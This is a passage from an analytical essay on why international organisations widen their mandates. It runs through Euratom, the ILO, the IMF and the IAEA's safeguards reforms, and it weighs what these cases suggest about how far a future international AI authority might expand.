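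He also doubted that spillover would carry a body into high politics, meaning matters such as war and national survival. He thought most international organisations would settle into a fixed task long before that point. Europe's history supports his view. In 1952 the six coal and steel countries signed a treaty for a common army, and in 1954 the French parliament refused to ratify it.

### Why Euratom stalled

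The six then looked for a less sensitive subject, and many of them thought nuclear power was one. Jean Monnet, the French official who had designed the coal and steel scheme, preferred an atomic energy community to a general common market, which he thought too ambitious. Nuclear power was new, so there were few established firms to protect, and it cost more than most countries could easily afford alone. In March 1957 the governments signed two treaties in Rome on the same day, one creating the EEC and the other the European Atomic Energy Community, or Euratom.

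Haas's followers could count the creation of the EEC and Euratom as spillover from coal and steel, but the later history of the two bodies is harder for them to explain. The EEC completed its customs union ahead of schedule, built a common farm policy and eventually became the main part of the European Union. Euratom still exists, but it never led to integration in other areas, and for years it struggled to do its own job.

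One reason is that the problem became less urgent, and a partial solution creates no pressure if its failure does no harm. In 1957, just after the Suez crisis, when Europe's oil supply looked insecure, three experts appointed by the governments proposed that the six should have 15,000 megawatts of nuclear capacity within ten years. Soon afterwards there was a glut of coal and oil was cheap, so hardly anybody suffered when the six fell far short of the target.

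Euratom's members also wanted different things from nuclear power. France had the largest programme, favoured reactors that ran on natural uranium, and was building a bomb, which it tested in 1960. Its partners leaned towards American reactors and American enriched fuel. Governments came to see nuclear technology as a source of national industrial strength, and each tried to get back what it paid into the joint research budget through contracts for its own firms and laboratories. The firms' main customers and funders were their own governments, so they had little reason to take their demands to Euratom.

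Euratom's staff could not do much about it either. President Charles de Gaulle refused a second term to Étienne Hirsch, the French president of Euratom's Commission, who had defended its independence. The treaty gave a central agency the exclusive right to arrange supplies of nuclear fuel, but France in particular often bypassed it. In 1971 the European Court of Justice ruled that France had broken its obligations. When the second five-year research programme ended in 1967, the governments could not agree on a third, and the research centres had to operate from year to year.

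Euratom and the EEC make a useful comparison because they had the same members, court and parliamentary assembly, and both treaties let governments add powers by unanimous vote. It is therefore hard to blame Euratom's failure on a lack of shared values or legal means. The two differed in their subject and in how the founders had defined their task. The EEC's treaty covered most of the economy and included the aim of an ever closer union, so its staff could trade a concession on farming for one on tariffs, while Euratom's staff had only nuclear energy to bargain over.

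Euratom did gain some power later. The European Court of Justice ruled in 2002 that Euratom could deal with the safety of nuclear installations as part of protecting people from radiation, and in 2009 the member governments adopted binding safety rules. This was closer to build-up than to spillover, since everything Euratom gained concerned nuclear energy.

### Haas at the International Labour Organization

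Haas applied his argument to the ILO in *Beyond the Nation-State* (1964) to see whether it worked outside Europe. The ILO was a reasonable choice because it had worked since 1919 on matters that affect nearly everyone, and because employers and trade unions vote there alongside governments, so interest groups already had a say in its decisions.

Haas found that the International Labour Organization (ILO) had taken on new tasks without gaining much power over its members. It began by writing labour standards, mostly with industrial countries in mind, and after 1945 it added technical aid for poorer countries and more work on human rights. Its most promising development was a procedure, set up in the early 1950s, that allowed unions to complain about governments that suppressed them, including governments that had not ratified the relevant conventions. But governments could still ignore the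 findings. Western, communist and newly independent states wanted different things from the ILO, and agreement on one programme did not make them more willing to accept its authority in another. Haas had argued in 1961 that cooperation in one kind of activity does not necessarily spread to others, even inside the same organisation.

From mid-1965 to early 1966, de Gaulle had French ministers boycott the EEC's main decision-making meetings, in what became known as the empty chair crisis. The boycott showed how much one leader could do, and in 1968 Haas responded by adding "dramatic political actors" to his theory. Niemann and Schmitter call this a step in the right direction but rather ad hoc. They have a point, because a theorist can use such an actor to explain almost any result after the fact.

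Haas went further in his 1975 monograph, *The Obsolescence of Regional Integration Theory*. He had come to think that researchers should shift their focus from regions to the wider interdependence between countries. The theory had largely ignored the world outside Europe, and by then economic shocks from outside were affecting European governments in different ways. Growth had also slowed, and critics observed that spillover seemed to work only in good economic times. The revival of European integration in the mid-1980s brought some scholars back to the theory, and in 2004 Haas wrote that its revised versions were "no longer obsolescent".

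### When publics object

Haas and Lindberg paid little attention to voters. They assumed that most people would tolerate integration as long as it made them richer, and that officials and interest groups could pursue it without much public involvement. Liesbet Hooghe and Gary Marks argued in 2009 that this was no longer true of the European Union. In their theory, postfunctionalism, connected problems still create pressure for international authority, but people also care who governs them. People who see their national identity as exclusive are likely to regard an international body's decisions as foreign imposition, and politicians can mobilise them against that body.

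Pressure to widen a body's mandate can grow while governments become less able to give way to it. French and Dutch voters' rejection of the EU's draft constitution in 2005 and Britain's vote to leave the EU in 2016 both fit this pattern well. Hooghe and colleagues expect the effect to matter most for organisations that are prominent and divisive in domestic politics, and most technical bodies are neither.

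Schmitter accepts much of this. He had expected controversy to eventually draw the public into supporting integration, and he concedes that the controversy came later than he expected and did more to turn people against integration. But he argues that governments under this sort of pressure still tend to prefer more joint action to less, though they scatter the new tasks among several institutions so that no single one looks too powerful. Other neofunctionalists point out that neither de Gaulle nor Margaret Thatcher stopped the EU's tasks from growing in the long run. The euro crisis after 2010 also helps their case, because governments created a permanent rescue fund and put the largest banks under a common supervisor, mostly without referendums and despite public anger in both creditor and debtor countries.

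That reply is fairly convincing for the eurozone, where leaving would have been ruinous and governments had few alternatives, but less so for a new body that members could leave with little harm to themselves.

### How much single-task bodies widen

The best available numbers come from the Measure of International Authority, a yearly dataset on 76 organisations compiled by Hooghe, Marks, Tobias Lenz and others. They use eight legal, financial and organisational indicators to count how many of 25 policy areas each organisation covers. They classify each organisation as general-purpose or task-specific by checking whether the language of its founding documents leaves its goals open or specifies them closely. The published comparison runs from 1950 to 2010.

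| | General-purpose | Task-specific |
|---|---|---|
| Organisations | 32 | 44 |
| Policy areas added between founding and 2010, on average | 6.2 | About 1 |
| Policy areas added per year, on average | 0.185 | 0.022 |
| Median number of member states | 10 | 110 |

Task-specific bodies expand much more slowly than general-purpose ones. At these rates, a general-purpose organisation adds a policy area about every five years and a task-specific one about every 45. Hooghe and colleagues attribute the gap to community, arguing that states with similar cultures, political systems and laws are more willing to sign the open-ended contracts that let a body take on new policy areas. The UN is a major exception, since its charter is open-ended even though nearly every state is a member.

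Hooghe, Lenz and Marks (2019) test this explanation in *Online appendix for "A Theory of International Organization"*, using 3,203 organisation-years and controlling for factors including members' wealth, number and inequality of power. Open-ended contracts and shared community are both associated with faster expansion into new policy areas. With community held constant, an organisation with an open-ended contract adds roughly one more policy area every nine years than one without. The rate of expansion differs little between organisations with richer and poorer members, or between those with and without a dominant member. Organisations with more democratic members expand faster in most versions of the test.

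The two main explanations are hard to separate, however. When the researchers use a statistical model designed for counts, the effect of the contract is no longer statistically significant once community is included. Causation could also run partly the other way. The researchers recode contracts every year, and a body that has already expanded its scope may rewrite its treaty in more open terms, as IOM did in the 1980s.

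The data divide policy into only 25 areas, so a body can take on a good deal of new work without being counted as wider. The sample also omits the FATF and the Montreal Protocol, two narrow regimes that did widen. Most of the organisations in it have a treaty, a standing staff and regular meetings, so the average for task-specific bodies may be too low for looser arrangements. *International authority*, the project's current data release, extends the policy counts to 2017 but covers the same kind of organisation.

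### A body founded for one technology

The default assumption should be that a worldwide, task-specific AI authority would stay within its subject for decades, because its members would lack most of the conditions that helped spillover in Europe. Some would not be democracies, the largest would be military rivals, and Chinese companies and civil society groups could not freely lobby the authority alongside American ones.

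Euratom is also a discouraging precedent, and probably a closer one than the European Coal and Steel Community. It dealt with a new technology that governments expected to bring wealth and military power, and several preferred their own programmes to a strong common one. Governments that think this way about AI would have reason to keep an AI authority weak even in its own field, and more reason to keep it out of others.

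The main argument on the other side is that AI's problems are more likely to spread into new areas than nuclear power's were, because people can apply the same model to biology, finance or weapons. Hooghe and colleagues allow one exception to their rule for this situation, in which a task-specific body may expand its scope to follow its problem. If the authority set safety rules for models that can help design pathogens, and someone evaded them by ordering the dangerous DNA from a supplier that did no checks, the gap would be obvious and the first two premises would hold.

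Interest groups and governments would still have to want the AI authority to fill the gap. They could instead give the job to a health body or set up a new one, as five European governments did with Schengen. Schmitter thought this kind of spill-around particularly attractive because it is easy and seldom controversial. The case for using the AI authority would be strongest where the additional work needed the same experts and access to models, and weakest where it needed access to something else, such as laboratories or missile forces.

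## Why staff seek new tasks and when governments let them

Haas and Lindberg treated an international body's staff as one source of spillover among several. Other scholars start with the staff and ask why they would want new subjects, and why the governments that pay for the body sometimes allow it. The two main answers lead to different predictions about which subjects a body will pick up and when it will drop them.

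### Two theories of what staff want

Principal-agent theory comes from economics, where it describes problems such as those between a company's owners and its managers. A principal hires an agent to do a job the principal lacks the time or skill for. The agent then knows more about the work than the principal and may have different goals for it. In an international body, the member governments are the principals and the secretariat is the agent.

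Cortell and Peterson's *Synthesizing Rationalist and Constructivist Approaches to International Organizations* describes two ways an agent can fail its principals. It can shirk, by doing less than they asked, or slip, by moving policy towards its own preferences. Mandate creep is often a kind of slippage. Governments can limit it by writing detailed instructions, vetting the people they appoint, demanding reports, and setting up a second body to check the first. These controls take time and money, so governments often put up with some slippage instead.

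Staff have more room to take on new tasks if they can use their budget and other tools without asking member governments first. They also have more room when decisions require consensus, because a single government can then stop the others from reversing something staff have already begun.

Many versions of the theory assume that staff want bigger budgets, more posts and more secure jobs. The American political scientists Michael Barnett and Martha Finnemore thought this left out too much. In a 1999 article and in their book *Rules for the World* (2004), they treated secretariats as bureaucracies with their own cultures. Staff who share training and office rules come to agree on what counts as a problem and what counts as a proper solution. They may then take on new subjects because they sincerely think their job requires it.

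Barnett and Finnemore used the example of the IMF, whose economists originally advised governments on how to close a gap in their foreign payments. When the advice did not work, the economists tended to conclude that they had to cover more of the economy, such as banking or state-owned firms, and the IMF's work broadened as a result.

| | Principal-agent theory | Bureaucratic culture |
|---|---|---|
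| What draws staff to a new subject | Money, posts and the favour of powerful members | A problem that their training tells them is theirs |
| After a failure | Members tighten control | Staff conclude that they need a wider remit |
| When powerful members lose interest | Staff drop the subject | Staff carry on, perhaps under another name |
| Two bodies with similar rules but different professions | They behave alike | They behave differently |

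These predictions are hard to separate because officials can believe in work that also brings them money. Cortell and Peterson combine the theories, using culture to explain what staff want and the rules to explain whether they get it. One of their cases is the WHO, which did not issue travel warnings before the outbreak of SARS, a severe lung disease. Its medical staff began issuing them during the outbreak in 2003, and Canada protested when they warned people against going to Toronto. Staff who only wanted to please the WHO's funders would probably not have done this. Governments later accepted the practice, and the health regulations they adopted in 2005 let the WHO make such recommendations. But the WHO gained this authority over a subject it already covered, so the case is weak evidence of how staff take on a new one.

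### UNESCO in bioethics and the OECD in health

UNESCO's move into bioethics, the ethics of medicine and biological research, does not fit either theory, since both suggest that staff will move into subjects close to what they already know. Littoz-Monnet argues that UNESCO's officials relied on outsiders for the expertise they lacked. In 1993 UNESCO set up a committee of outside scientists, lawyers and philosophers. Working with these experts enabled the secretariat to draft standards, made those standards credible, and kept a potentially divisive subject from turning into a political fight. UNESCO's members then adopted declarations on the human genome in 1997, on genetic data in 2003 and on bioethics in general in 2005.

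Littoz-Monnet adds the condition that governments must not already be deadlocked over the policy. Her wider project, described in the Geneva Graduate Institute's *How International Bureaucrats Shape Bioethics*, compares UNESCO with the WHO and the UN's food agency. All three extended their work into bioethics, to different degrees.

None of UNESCO's three declarations is binding, which probably made them easier for governments to accept.

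The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a body of mostly rich countries that began work in 1961, entered the health field by treating health as an economic matter. By the 1980s it was publishing comparisons of its members' health spending. It later moved towards the centre of the field. Health ministers held their first OECD meeting in 2004, and in 2011 the OECD, the WHO and the EU's statistical office jointly published a standard method for counting health spending. A few economists with good data were enough to get the OECD into the field, but to become central it also needed health ministries to treat it as their own forum.

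### Which bodies widened during COVID-19

UNESCO and the OECD both succeeded, and successes alone can't show how often staff try and fail, or don't try at all. Debre and Dijkstra (2021), in *COVID‐19 and Policy Responses by International Organizations*, looked instead at 75 major bodies in the first wave of the pandemic, from March to June 2020. They went through the bodies' websites and scored each response from 0 to 5:

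- 22 bodies did nothing or only issued statements (0 or 1).
- 35 used their existing tools and stayed within their existing subjects (2 or 3). The World Trade Organization, for example, published a few updates on trade statistics.
- 18 took on new tasks or created new tools (4 or 5). The Organization for Security and Co-operation in Europe, a security body, began to provide humanitarian aid.

The top group includes the IMF, which created new credit lines but stayed within its existing subjects, so fewer than 18 bodies widened their scope.

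Secretariat size was one of the best predictors of a strong response. Large secretariats could reassign people and were more likely to have someone who knew the subject, while many of the 75 bodies employ fewer than 50 people. General-purpose bodies responded more strongly than task-specific ones, as Hooghe and colleagues would expect. There was only weak evidence that bodies responded more strongly when staff had the formal power to propose policy, and none that they did so when a former head of government or foreign minister was in charge.

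Debre and Dijkstra also expected bodies that work on health, trade or borders to respond more, because the pandemic hit those fields hardest, but found no clear difference. This counts against the view that bodies expand mainly because problems are connected. It suggests that a body needs people who are free to work on a new problem, even one close to its mandate.

Having both the United States and China as members did not seem to limit a body's new work. This would be encouraging for an AI authority, but the measure is crude and the period was unusual. Many governing bodies could not meet, so neither government had much chance to object. Four months is also too short to tell whether the new work lasted.

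### What job postings show

Debre and Dijkstra studied one crisis that affected everybody, so their results are limited evidence of which subjects staff choose. Liu's *The Scope Expansion of International Organizations* (2026) tests this more directly. Liu argues that staff take the initiative but follow the interests of the major principal, the member state whose money, attention and support matter most to a body. Secure careers and interesting work depend on staying relevant to that state. If Liu is right, a body can be expected to expand into a new subject when its major principal starts to care about it, and to pull back when the principal loses interest.

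Liu interviewed 14 people with experience at 11 bodies, and several described something like this. One ILO officer said a senior leader preferred climate work because "that is where the future lies, not these labor issues". At the Caribbean Development Bank, staff and many members wanted more private-sector projects, but Canada was not interested and the idea made little progress. Canada did want work on gender, and that work grew.

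To measure what bodies do from day to day, Liu collected 630,500 job postings from 234 bodies, covering 2007 to 2024. A posting describes the tasks a new employee will perform. Its readers are job candidates, so a body has less reason to exaggerate than in a report to governments. Liu sorted 3,106 postings by hand and used them to train a language model to sort the rest into 27 categories: the 25 policy areas that Hooghe and colleagues use, plus AI and administrative support. Liu split each posting equally among the categories it covered, so agriculture, development and trade would each count as a third of a job that covered all three. Liu then averaged these shares across each body's postings.

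An international organisation's work can come to look very different from its formal mandate. UNESCO's formal responsibility for education has not changed since its founding, but education has taken up a shrinking share of its new jobs. At the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which promotes and inspects civilian nuclear technology, only about 60 per cent of the work concerned energy, and the rest included health, the environment and agriculture. Under its statute, the IAEA is meant to promote peaceful uses of nuclear technology, such as breeding better crops. Much of this work was therefore always within its mandate and isn't necessarily mandate creep.

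#### The comparison around ChatGPT

The release of ChatGPT in November 2022 suddenly made AI a pressing subject for governments. Liu used it to compare 48 bodies whose major principal had paid more attention to AI with a larger group whose major principal had not. A control group of 24 bodies worked on subjects far from AI, such as livestock in Africa. For each of the two main groups, Liu estimated this equation:

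$$Y_{it} = \alpha + \beta(\text{Treated}_i \times \text{Post}_t) + \gamma_i + \delta_t + \varepsilon_{it}$$

$Y_{it}$ is the share of body $i$'s job focus devoted to telecommunications and AI in quarter $t$. The term $\gamma_i$ accounts for lasting differences between bodies, $\delta_t$ accounts for changes that affected all of them in a given quarter, and $\varepsilon_{it}$ is the remaining error. The coefficient $\beta$ is the extra change in the treated bodies after the release, compared with the control bodies. It is a fair estimate of the release's effect only if the two groups would have moved in parallel without it, and Liu found no clear difference in their trends before the release.

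Among bodies whose major principal had increased its attention to AI, the estimated rise was 23.7 percentage points, and it was greater where one state's economy was much larger than those of the other leading members. Among the other bodies, there was no statistically significant effect.

Liu found a similar pattern for climate change around the Paris negotiations of 2015, although that comparison had only four control bodies. The 2016 American election allowed a test of the reverse case, because the new president cared much less about climate change while the problem remained as serious as before. In the following year, the climate focus of development bodies in which the United States had the largest economy fell by about 26 percentage points relative to bodies that other states led. Across all US-led bodies, the fall was about 9 points and was not statistically significant.

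The 26-point gap is hard to take literally, though its direction is more believable than its size. The World Bank was one of these 11 development bodies, and environmental work made up less than a fifth of its job focus on average between 2007 and 2024. Part of the gap probably came from increases at the bodies in the comparison group, or from noise.

#### Money did not come first

Liu tested whether government funding explained the new work by matching the postings to 342,812 records of earmarked contributions, which donors restrict to particular purposes. Among the 90 bodies that appeared in both datasets, more earmarked climate money in one year did not predict more climate work one, two or three years later.

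Staff seem to have taken on climate work without waiting for earmarked money. Liu did not run the same test for AI, and the result does not rule out other pressure, such as a threat to the core budget or a call from a finance ministry. Julia Gray, another political scientist, argues that many economic organisations have widened their scope to attract outside funding and survive longer, and that they often don't carry out the new work. Her argument and Liu's result are compatible if staff expand in the hope of money that may never arrive.

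#### How far to trust the AI result

The AI result is weaker than the 23.7-point rise makes it look. Liu combined AI with telecommunications because few postings concerned AI itself, and AI accounted for well under 1 per cent of job focus across all the bodies, so most of the rise is probably growth in other digital work. The language model also missed about a quarter of the AI postings in its test set, its worst score in any category.

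Nearly all the bodies behind the rise were also European, and most were institutions or agencies of the EU, which passed several digital laws at about the same time. One of these laws, which entered into force in January 2023, gave the EU's banking, insurance and securities regulators the job of overseeing technology suppliers to financial firms. If laws like this caused the hiring, the expansion was authorised and had little to do with staff guessing what a powerful member wanted. Liu shows that the result holds when the European Commission is excluded, but the EU agencies stay in the sample.

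The timing result is also somewhat fragile. When Liu dropped the control group and looked only for a jump at the release, the estimate was about 21 points with the initial quarter included, but about 11 points and no longer statistically significant without it.

Liu's choice of major principal is also debatable. Liu picks the member with the largest gross domestic product (GDP), which for the Asian Development Bank is the United States, but attributes the bank's climate work to Japan's influence.

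Liu measured a state's attention to AI by counting mentions of it in speeches to the UN General Assembly, but made exceptions for the United States, China and Indonesia. Although all three had mentioned AI, Liu judged that they had not made its international governance a priority, because the United States relied on companies and its own agencies, China accepted governance only through the UN, and Indonesia was mainly interested in redistribution to poorer countries. These readings are defensible, but they put the IAEA, the WHO, UNESCO and many other global bodies in the group that Liu did not expect to expand. That group also includes the International Telecommunication Union, although Liu meant to leave out bodies whose core subject was telecommunications. If Liu had counted the United States as interested, many bodies that showed no clear change would have moved to the group Liu expected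 to expand, and the effect would probably have shrunk.

Job postings also measure scope and not authority, so they can't show whether any of these bodies gained power over its members.

### Where tolerance ended at the IMF

The IMF illustrates both staff initiative and its limits. Its legal mandate has not changed since 1978. One of its main jobs is surveillance, in which staff review members' economic policies. Over the years, its Executive Board has let them cover any policy that is "macrocritical", meaning important to economic stability, a test that almost anything can meet. Between 2018 and 2022, the Board approved strategies on governance, social spending, digital money, climate change and gender.

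*The Evolving Application of the IMF's Mandate* (2024), by the IMF's Independent Evaluation Office, examined how the IMF took on new work. It concluded that the work was lawful and that members broadly agreed it was relevant. But the Managing Director, who heads the staff, had started the process in all five cases. Management set out its priorities in a regular policy agenda, which came out so often that management had an incentive to add new subjects just to avoid repetition.

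The Board held 28 meetings on the five strategies, but most directors thought the Managing Director and a few powerful members had largely driven the choices, and many said it was hard to correct course once the process had started. The Board approved each strategy, so this was authorised expansion. Cortell and Peterson would call it agenda setting, in which staff persuade governments to agree to what the staff want.

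Governments approved the new work more readily than they funded it. The budget stayed mostly flat in real terms, so the IMF relied on savings, reallocation and staff overtime. It had to scale back some strategies after publishing them. The IMF Independent Evaluation Office also found that the IMF could not say how much of its budget went to each subject, because its time-recording system did not track this. The IMF had never dropped any of the newer subjects, and its staff were already starting work on AI.

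The United States, the IMF's largest shareholder, objected before the evaluation appeared. In September 2023 Jay Shambaugh, a senior Treasury official in the Biden administration, said that the IMF "should not be experts on climate issues" and should rely on the World Bank and others for that (*Remarks at the Center for Global Development on the IMF*). The IMF responded by promising to keep to its own area of work, according to the BBC's *IMF pledges to stay in 'our lane' on climate*.

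In the same speech, Shambaugh supported IMF lending for climate policy through the Resilience and Sustainability Trust, a fund that helps countries prepare for long-term risks such as climate change and pandemics. His position fits poorly with the simplest version of Liu's theory, because the major principal cared a good deal about climate change and still did not want the IMF to build up its own expertise in it. Liu allows for such cases, since governments can choose among many bodies and would rather divide the work than have each one do everything.

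Bessent's complaint in April 2025 went further because he objected to the subjects themselves. Kitco's *US Treasury's Bessent urges IMF, World Bank refocus core missions* (2025) also quotes him as saying that the administration would work with the IMF and World Bank "so long as they can stay true to their missions". This condition was somewhat credible because the president had ordered a review of American membership in all intergovernmental organisations that February, as the Bretton Woods Project noted.

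The IMF has since retreated. In *World Bank and IMF's lack of climate action could make countries bystanders*, a critical opinion article, Sibaja and Sward (2026) write that Managing Director Kristalina Georgieva agreed with Bessent on the need to refocus and cut the budget for climate work by 27 per cent. The IMF and the World Bank barely mentioned climate at their annual meetings in Bangkok in October 2026, according to *World Bank, IMF sideline climate at Bangkok meetings* (Walker and Costa, 2026).

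*Bessent Urges IMF and World Bank to Refocus on Core Missions* (2026) reports Bessent's view that the IMF was "making progress at getting back to basics" but had to do more on global trade and payments imbalances. He wanted it to make room by reducing less valuable work, such as lending through the Resilience and Sustainability Trust, which the Treasury had supported three years earlier.

The World Bank has changed its language on climate more than its lending. Its climate finance reached about $48 billion in the 2026 financial year, nearly double the level five years earlier, according to the Center for Global Development's *Climate at the IMF and World Bank*. In June 2026 the Bank dropped its target of devoting 45 per cent of its finance to climate, but extended its climate plan indefinitely. Sibaja and Sward note that its president now prefers to talk about resilient investments. This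 is closer to what Barnett and Finnemore would predict, which is that staff continue the work under another name. But lending may also have stayed high because borrowers still want the money and projects take years to prepare.

### Staff and an AI authority

The staff of an AI authority would probably have both kinds of motive. Specialists who test AI models for dangerous biological knowledge would see gaps in biosecurity that they thought they could help fill, and their managers would want the authority to stay relevant. They could expand the authority's work somewhat without much resistance by hiring biologists, publishing studies and convening outside experts, as UNESCO did.

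Going further would be harder, partly because the authority might have two major principals, the United States and China. Principal-agent theorists would expect disagreement between the two countries to give staff more freedom, provided staff could act without prior approval. But Liu found that bodies expanded more when one state dominated the leading members. Governments' priorities can also change quickly, as they did before Britain and the United States renamed their AI safety institutes in 2025.

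Staff could also misread a government's concern about a problem as support for their own plans. The government may prefer another body to supply the expertise, as the Biden administration did on climate.

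## How the nuclear agency gained stronger inspections and where it stopped

Most of the IMF's new subjects came from its own management. The nuclear agency, the IAEA, instead gained much of its present power after Iraq's secret bomb programme, two reactor accidents and the attacks of September 2001 frightened governments. Their responses ranged from giving the agency a right to enter buildings at short notice to adopting a non-binding action plan. People who propose an international AI agency often take the IAEA as their model, as Belfield (2024) does in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*.

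### Safeguards before 1991

Under its statute, which took effect in 1957, the IAEA is supposed to promote nuclear technology and make sure, as far as it can, that nobody uses its help for military purposes. The checks for military use are called safeguards. Inspectors measure nuclear material, compare the results with the operator's records, and use seals and cameras to detect whether anyone has moved material between visits.

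At first safeguards covered only particular items, such as a reactor or a batch of fuel that a country had imported on condition that the IAEA could check it. The first case, in 1959, was three tonnes of Canadian uranium for a Japanese research reactor. A country could therefore run a safeguarded reactor next to one that inspectors never saw. India, Israel and Pakistan still have agreements that cover only particular items, according to the Nuclear Weapons Ban Monitor (2026), a yearly survey by supporters of a ban on nuclear weapons.

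The Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), in force since 1970, changed this for most of the world. States without nuclear weapons promised not to acquire them and to accept safeguards on all the nuclear material in their peaceful programmes, known as full-scope or comprehensive safeguards. The five states that had tested a bomb before 1967 made neither promise. The IAEA's statute already let the agency apply safeguards when states asked for them, so governments could add the new task through the NPT without amending the statute. Each state then signed its own agreement with the IAEA.

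The states that had to accept inspections limited them. West Germany and Japan, which had large civilian nuclear industries, feared that inspectors would disrupt production and leak commercial secrets. Under the model agreement of 1971, routine inspectors therefore go only to agreed points where declared material is stored or passes through. They aim to detect in good time if a state diverts a "significant quantity", roughly the amount needed for one bomb. This is 8 kilograms of plutonium, or highly enriched uranium containing 25 kilograms of the isotope uranium-235.

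### What inspectors missed in Iraq

Iraq joined the NPT in 1969 and declared a small programme, mostly at the Tuwaitha research centre near Baghdad. Inspectors came about twice a year to check the fuel of its research reactors. They saw only a few buildings in the large complex because the others supposedly contained no nuclear material. In November 1990, while the Iraqi army occupied Kuwait, they checked the fuel again and found all of it in place.

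In April 1991, after the Gulf War, the UN Security Council ordered Iraq to give up any nuclear weapons programme and gave the IAEA the job of finding and dismantling it. Inspectors could now go anywhere in Iraq. In June, at a military site near Falluja, they photographed trucks driving off with parts of enrichment machines while Iraqi soldiers fired over their heads. In July Iraq admitted that it had been enriching uranium by several methods. The most advanced used huge electromagnets, which the United States had tried in the 1940s and then abandoned as inefficient, so hardly anyone was looking for it.

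The inspectors also found a centrifuge programme and a centre for weapons design. Some of the secret work, including separating a few grams of plutonium, had taken place at Tuwaitha, close to the buildings they had been inspecting for years. In 1995 Iraq also admitted to a crash programme that it had started after invading Kuwait and that the war had interrupted. It had planned to take the enriched uranium out of its safeguarded fuel and make a bomb between inspections.

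Western intelligence services had also missed most of Iraq's undeclared nuclear work. But the IAEA's failure followed directly from its rules, because inspectors were checking Iraq's accounts of its declared material, and those accounts were correct. The agreement let the agency ask for a "special inspection" elsewhere if it thought a state's information was inadequate, but the IAEA had never used this right to look for a hidden plant and had no information about where to look.

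### Reforms under existing law and reforms that needed consent

The IAEA began with the powers it already had. In February 1992 its Board of Governors, which now has 35 member states, reaffirmed the right to special inspections. It also asked states to report a new nuclear facility as soon as they decided to build it. Previously, they could wait until 180 days before nuclear material arrived.

North Korea tested the agency's inspection powers within a year. Samples suggested that it had separated plutonium more often than it had declared, and American satellite photographs pointed to two undeclared waste sites. The IAEA requested a special inspection in February 1993. North Korea refused, and in March it announced that it would leave the NPT. The agency has not requested a special inspection from an unwilling state since. The only other case was in Romania in 1992, where the new government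 invited the inspection. So the IAEA had the legal power to request special inspections, but it could make little use of it against a state that was prepared to leave the treaty.

In 1993 the secretariat started work on a larger reform, and its lawyers divided the proposals into those that existing agreements allowed and those that needed new consent from each state. The Board endorsed the first group in 1995. Governments negotiated a model Additional Protocol for the second group, and the Board approved it in May 1997.

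| Gap that Iraq exposed | Reform under existing agreements | Reform under the Additional Protocol |
|---|---|---|
| Inspectors saw only declared material | Swabs for traces of nuclear material wherever inspectors already had access | Access to any building on a nuclear site, and to some places elsewhere |
| The state controlled the information | Earlier design information, satellite images, and voluntary reports on trade | Declarations on uranium mines, fuel research, and the making and export of key equipment |
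| The state knew when inspectors would come | Some unannounced visits to the agreed points | Usually 24 hours' notice, or two hours if inspectors are already on the site |

Governments may restrict what inspectors see under the protocol to protect commercial or military secrets, but the protocol still lets the IAEA try to establish that a state has no undeclared nuclear material. Without it, the agency can usually conclude only that the material the state has declared is still in peaceful use.

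In Schmitter's terms, this was build-up, meaning the agency gained more authority over the same subject. The protocol binds only the states that have agreed to it.

The agency came closer to mandate creep in the way it plans inspections. Its staff used to plan them mostly plant by plant, but gradually began assessing each country as a whole. From about 2012, Russia and several other states objected that staff could now treat countries differently, perhaps based on Western intelligence, and that members had never agreed to this. The secretariat responded in 2014 with a long document of assurances. The IAEA's *Strengthening the Effectiveness and Improving the Efficiency of Agency Safeguards* (2025) describes the current method. Staff list the ways a state could get material for a bomb, estimate how long each would take, and concentrate inspections on the quickest. They have done this for 45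 states with the protocol in force. In almost all of them, the expected number of inspections stayed the same or fell.

The IAEA also maintains that the method neither changes anyone's rights nor reinterprets them. That is correct about access, since inspectors still enter only the places the agreements allow. But deciding how closely to watch each country is also a form of power. Staff consulted governments about the method, and the General Conference welcomed the staff's explanations, but no state had to give new consent.

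### Who accepts the Additional Protocol

By 30 June 2025, 191 states had safeguards agreements in force, and 144 of them also had an Additional Protocol. Most of the other 47 have little or no nuclear industry. The Nuclear Weapons Ban Monitor lists ten states that had nuclear facilities but no protocol in force at the end of 2025. Algeria, Belarus, Iran and Malaysia had signed one but not brought it into force. Argentina, Brazil, Egypt, Saudi Arabia, Syria and Venezuela had taken no steps towards one.

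Their reasons vary. Egypt has long refused new obligations while Israel stays outside the NPT. Brazil wants to protect its centrifuge designs and its plans for a nuclear-powered submarine, and it opposes making a voluntary measure the standard for everyone, as Hiroshima for Peace reports. The European Union, by contrast, described the safeguards agreement and the protocol together as "the current verification standard" in a statement to the Board published by its diplomatic service, the EEAS. Brazil's legal position matches a draft text for an NPT review conference, which described joining the protocol as a sovereign decision that becomes binding only once the protocol is in force.

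Nearly thirty years after the Board approved the protocol, three-quarters of states have accepted it, a good result for such an intrusive measure. But a government with something to hide can decline, as Syria did for years. Staying out attracts some suspicion, though Brazil and Argentina have tolerated that without much trouble.

### Chernobyl, September 2001 and Fukushima

Three other shocks also led to new work for the IAEA, with very different results.

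| Shock | First main result | Time taken | Legal force |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chernobyl, April 1986 | Conventions on early warning and on emergency help | Five months | Binding on states that join |
| Iraq, 1991 | Additional Protocol | Six years | Binding on states that join |
| Attacks of September 2001 | Programme on nuclear security | Six months | Advice and services, largely paid for by donors |
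| Fukushima, March 2011 | Action plan on nuclear safety | Six months | None |

The Soviet government said nothing publicly about the Chernobyl accident for two days, until Swedish monitors picked up the radiation. Experts then drafted two conventions in about four weeks that summer. One requires a state to warn others if an accident could spread radiation across a border, and the other covers how a state can ask for help. Governments have to do very little under either convention unless something goes wrong, and Mikhail Gorbachev's government wanted to look cooperative. Neither convention gave the IAEA a right to inspect reactors. A binding convention on reactor safety followed in 1994, but it relies on governments reviewing one another's reports.

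Nuclear security means protecting nuclear material and plants against theft and sabotage. The IAEA had published advice on it since the 1970s, although its statute does not mention the subject. Its General Conference happened to meet the week after the September 2001 attacks and asked for a review, and in March 2002 the Board approved a plan in principle. The agency began to train guards and customs officers, supply equipment and send advisers when states asked. A fund of voluntary donations paid for most of this. Binding rules took far longer. In 2005 states agreed to widen a treaty that had mainly covered material in international transport, but the change took effect only in 2016.

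After the Fukushima accident in 2011, the IAEA's director general, Yukiya Amano, proposed that international teams check one in ten of the world's reactors, chosen at random, over three years. Several governments with large nuclear industries resisted, and the action plan that members adopted that September only encouraged states to invite review teams. Switzerland later proposed an amendment to the 1994 safety convention, but in 2015 the parties settled for a non-binding declaration of principles.

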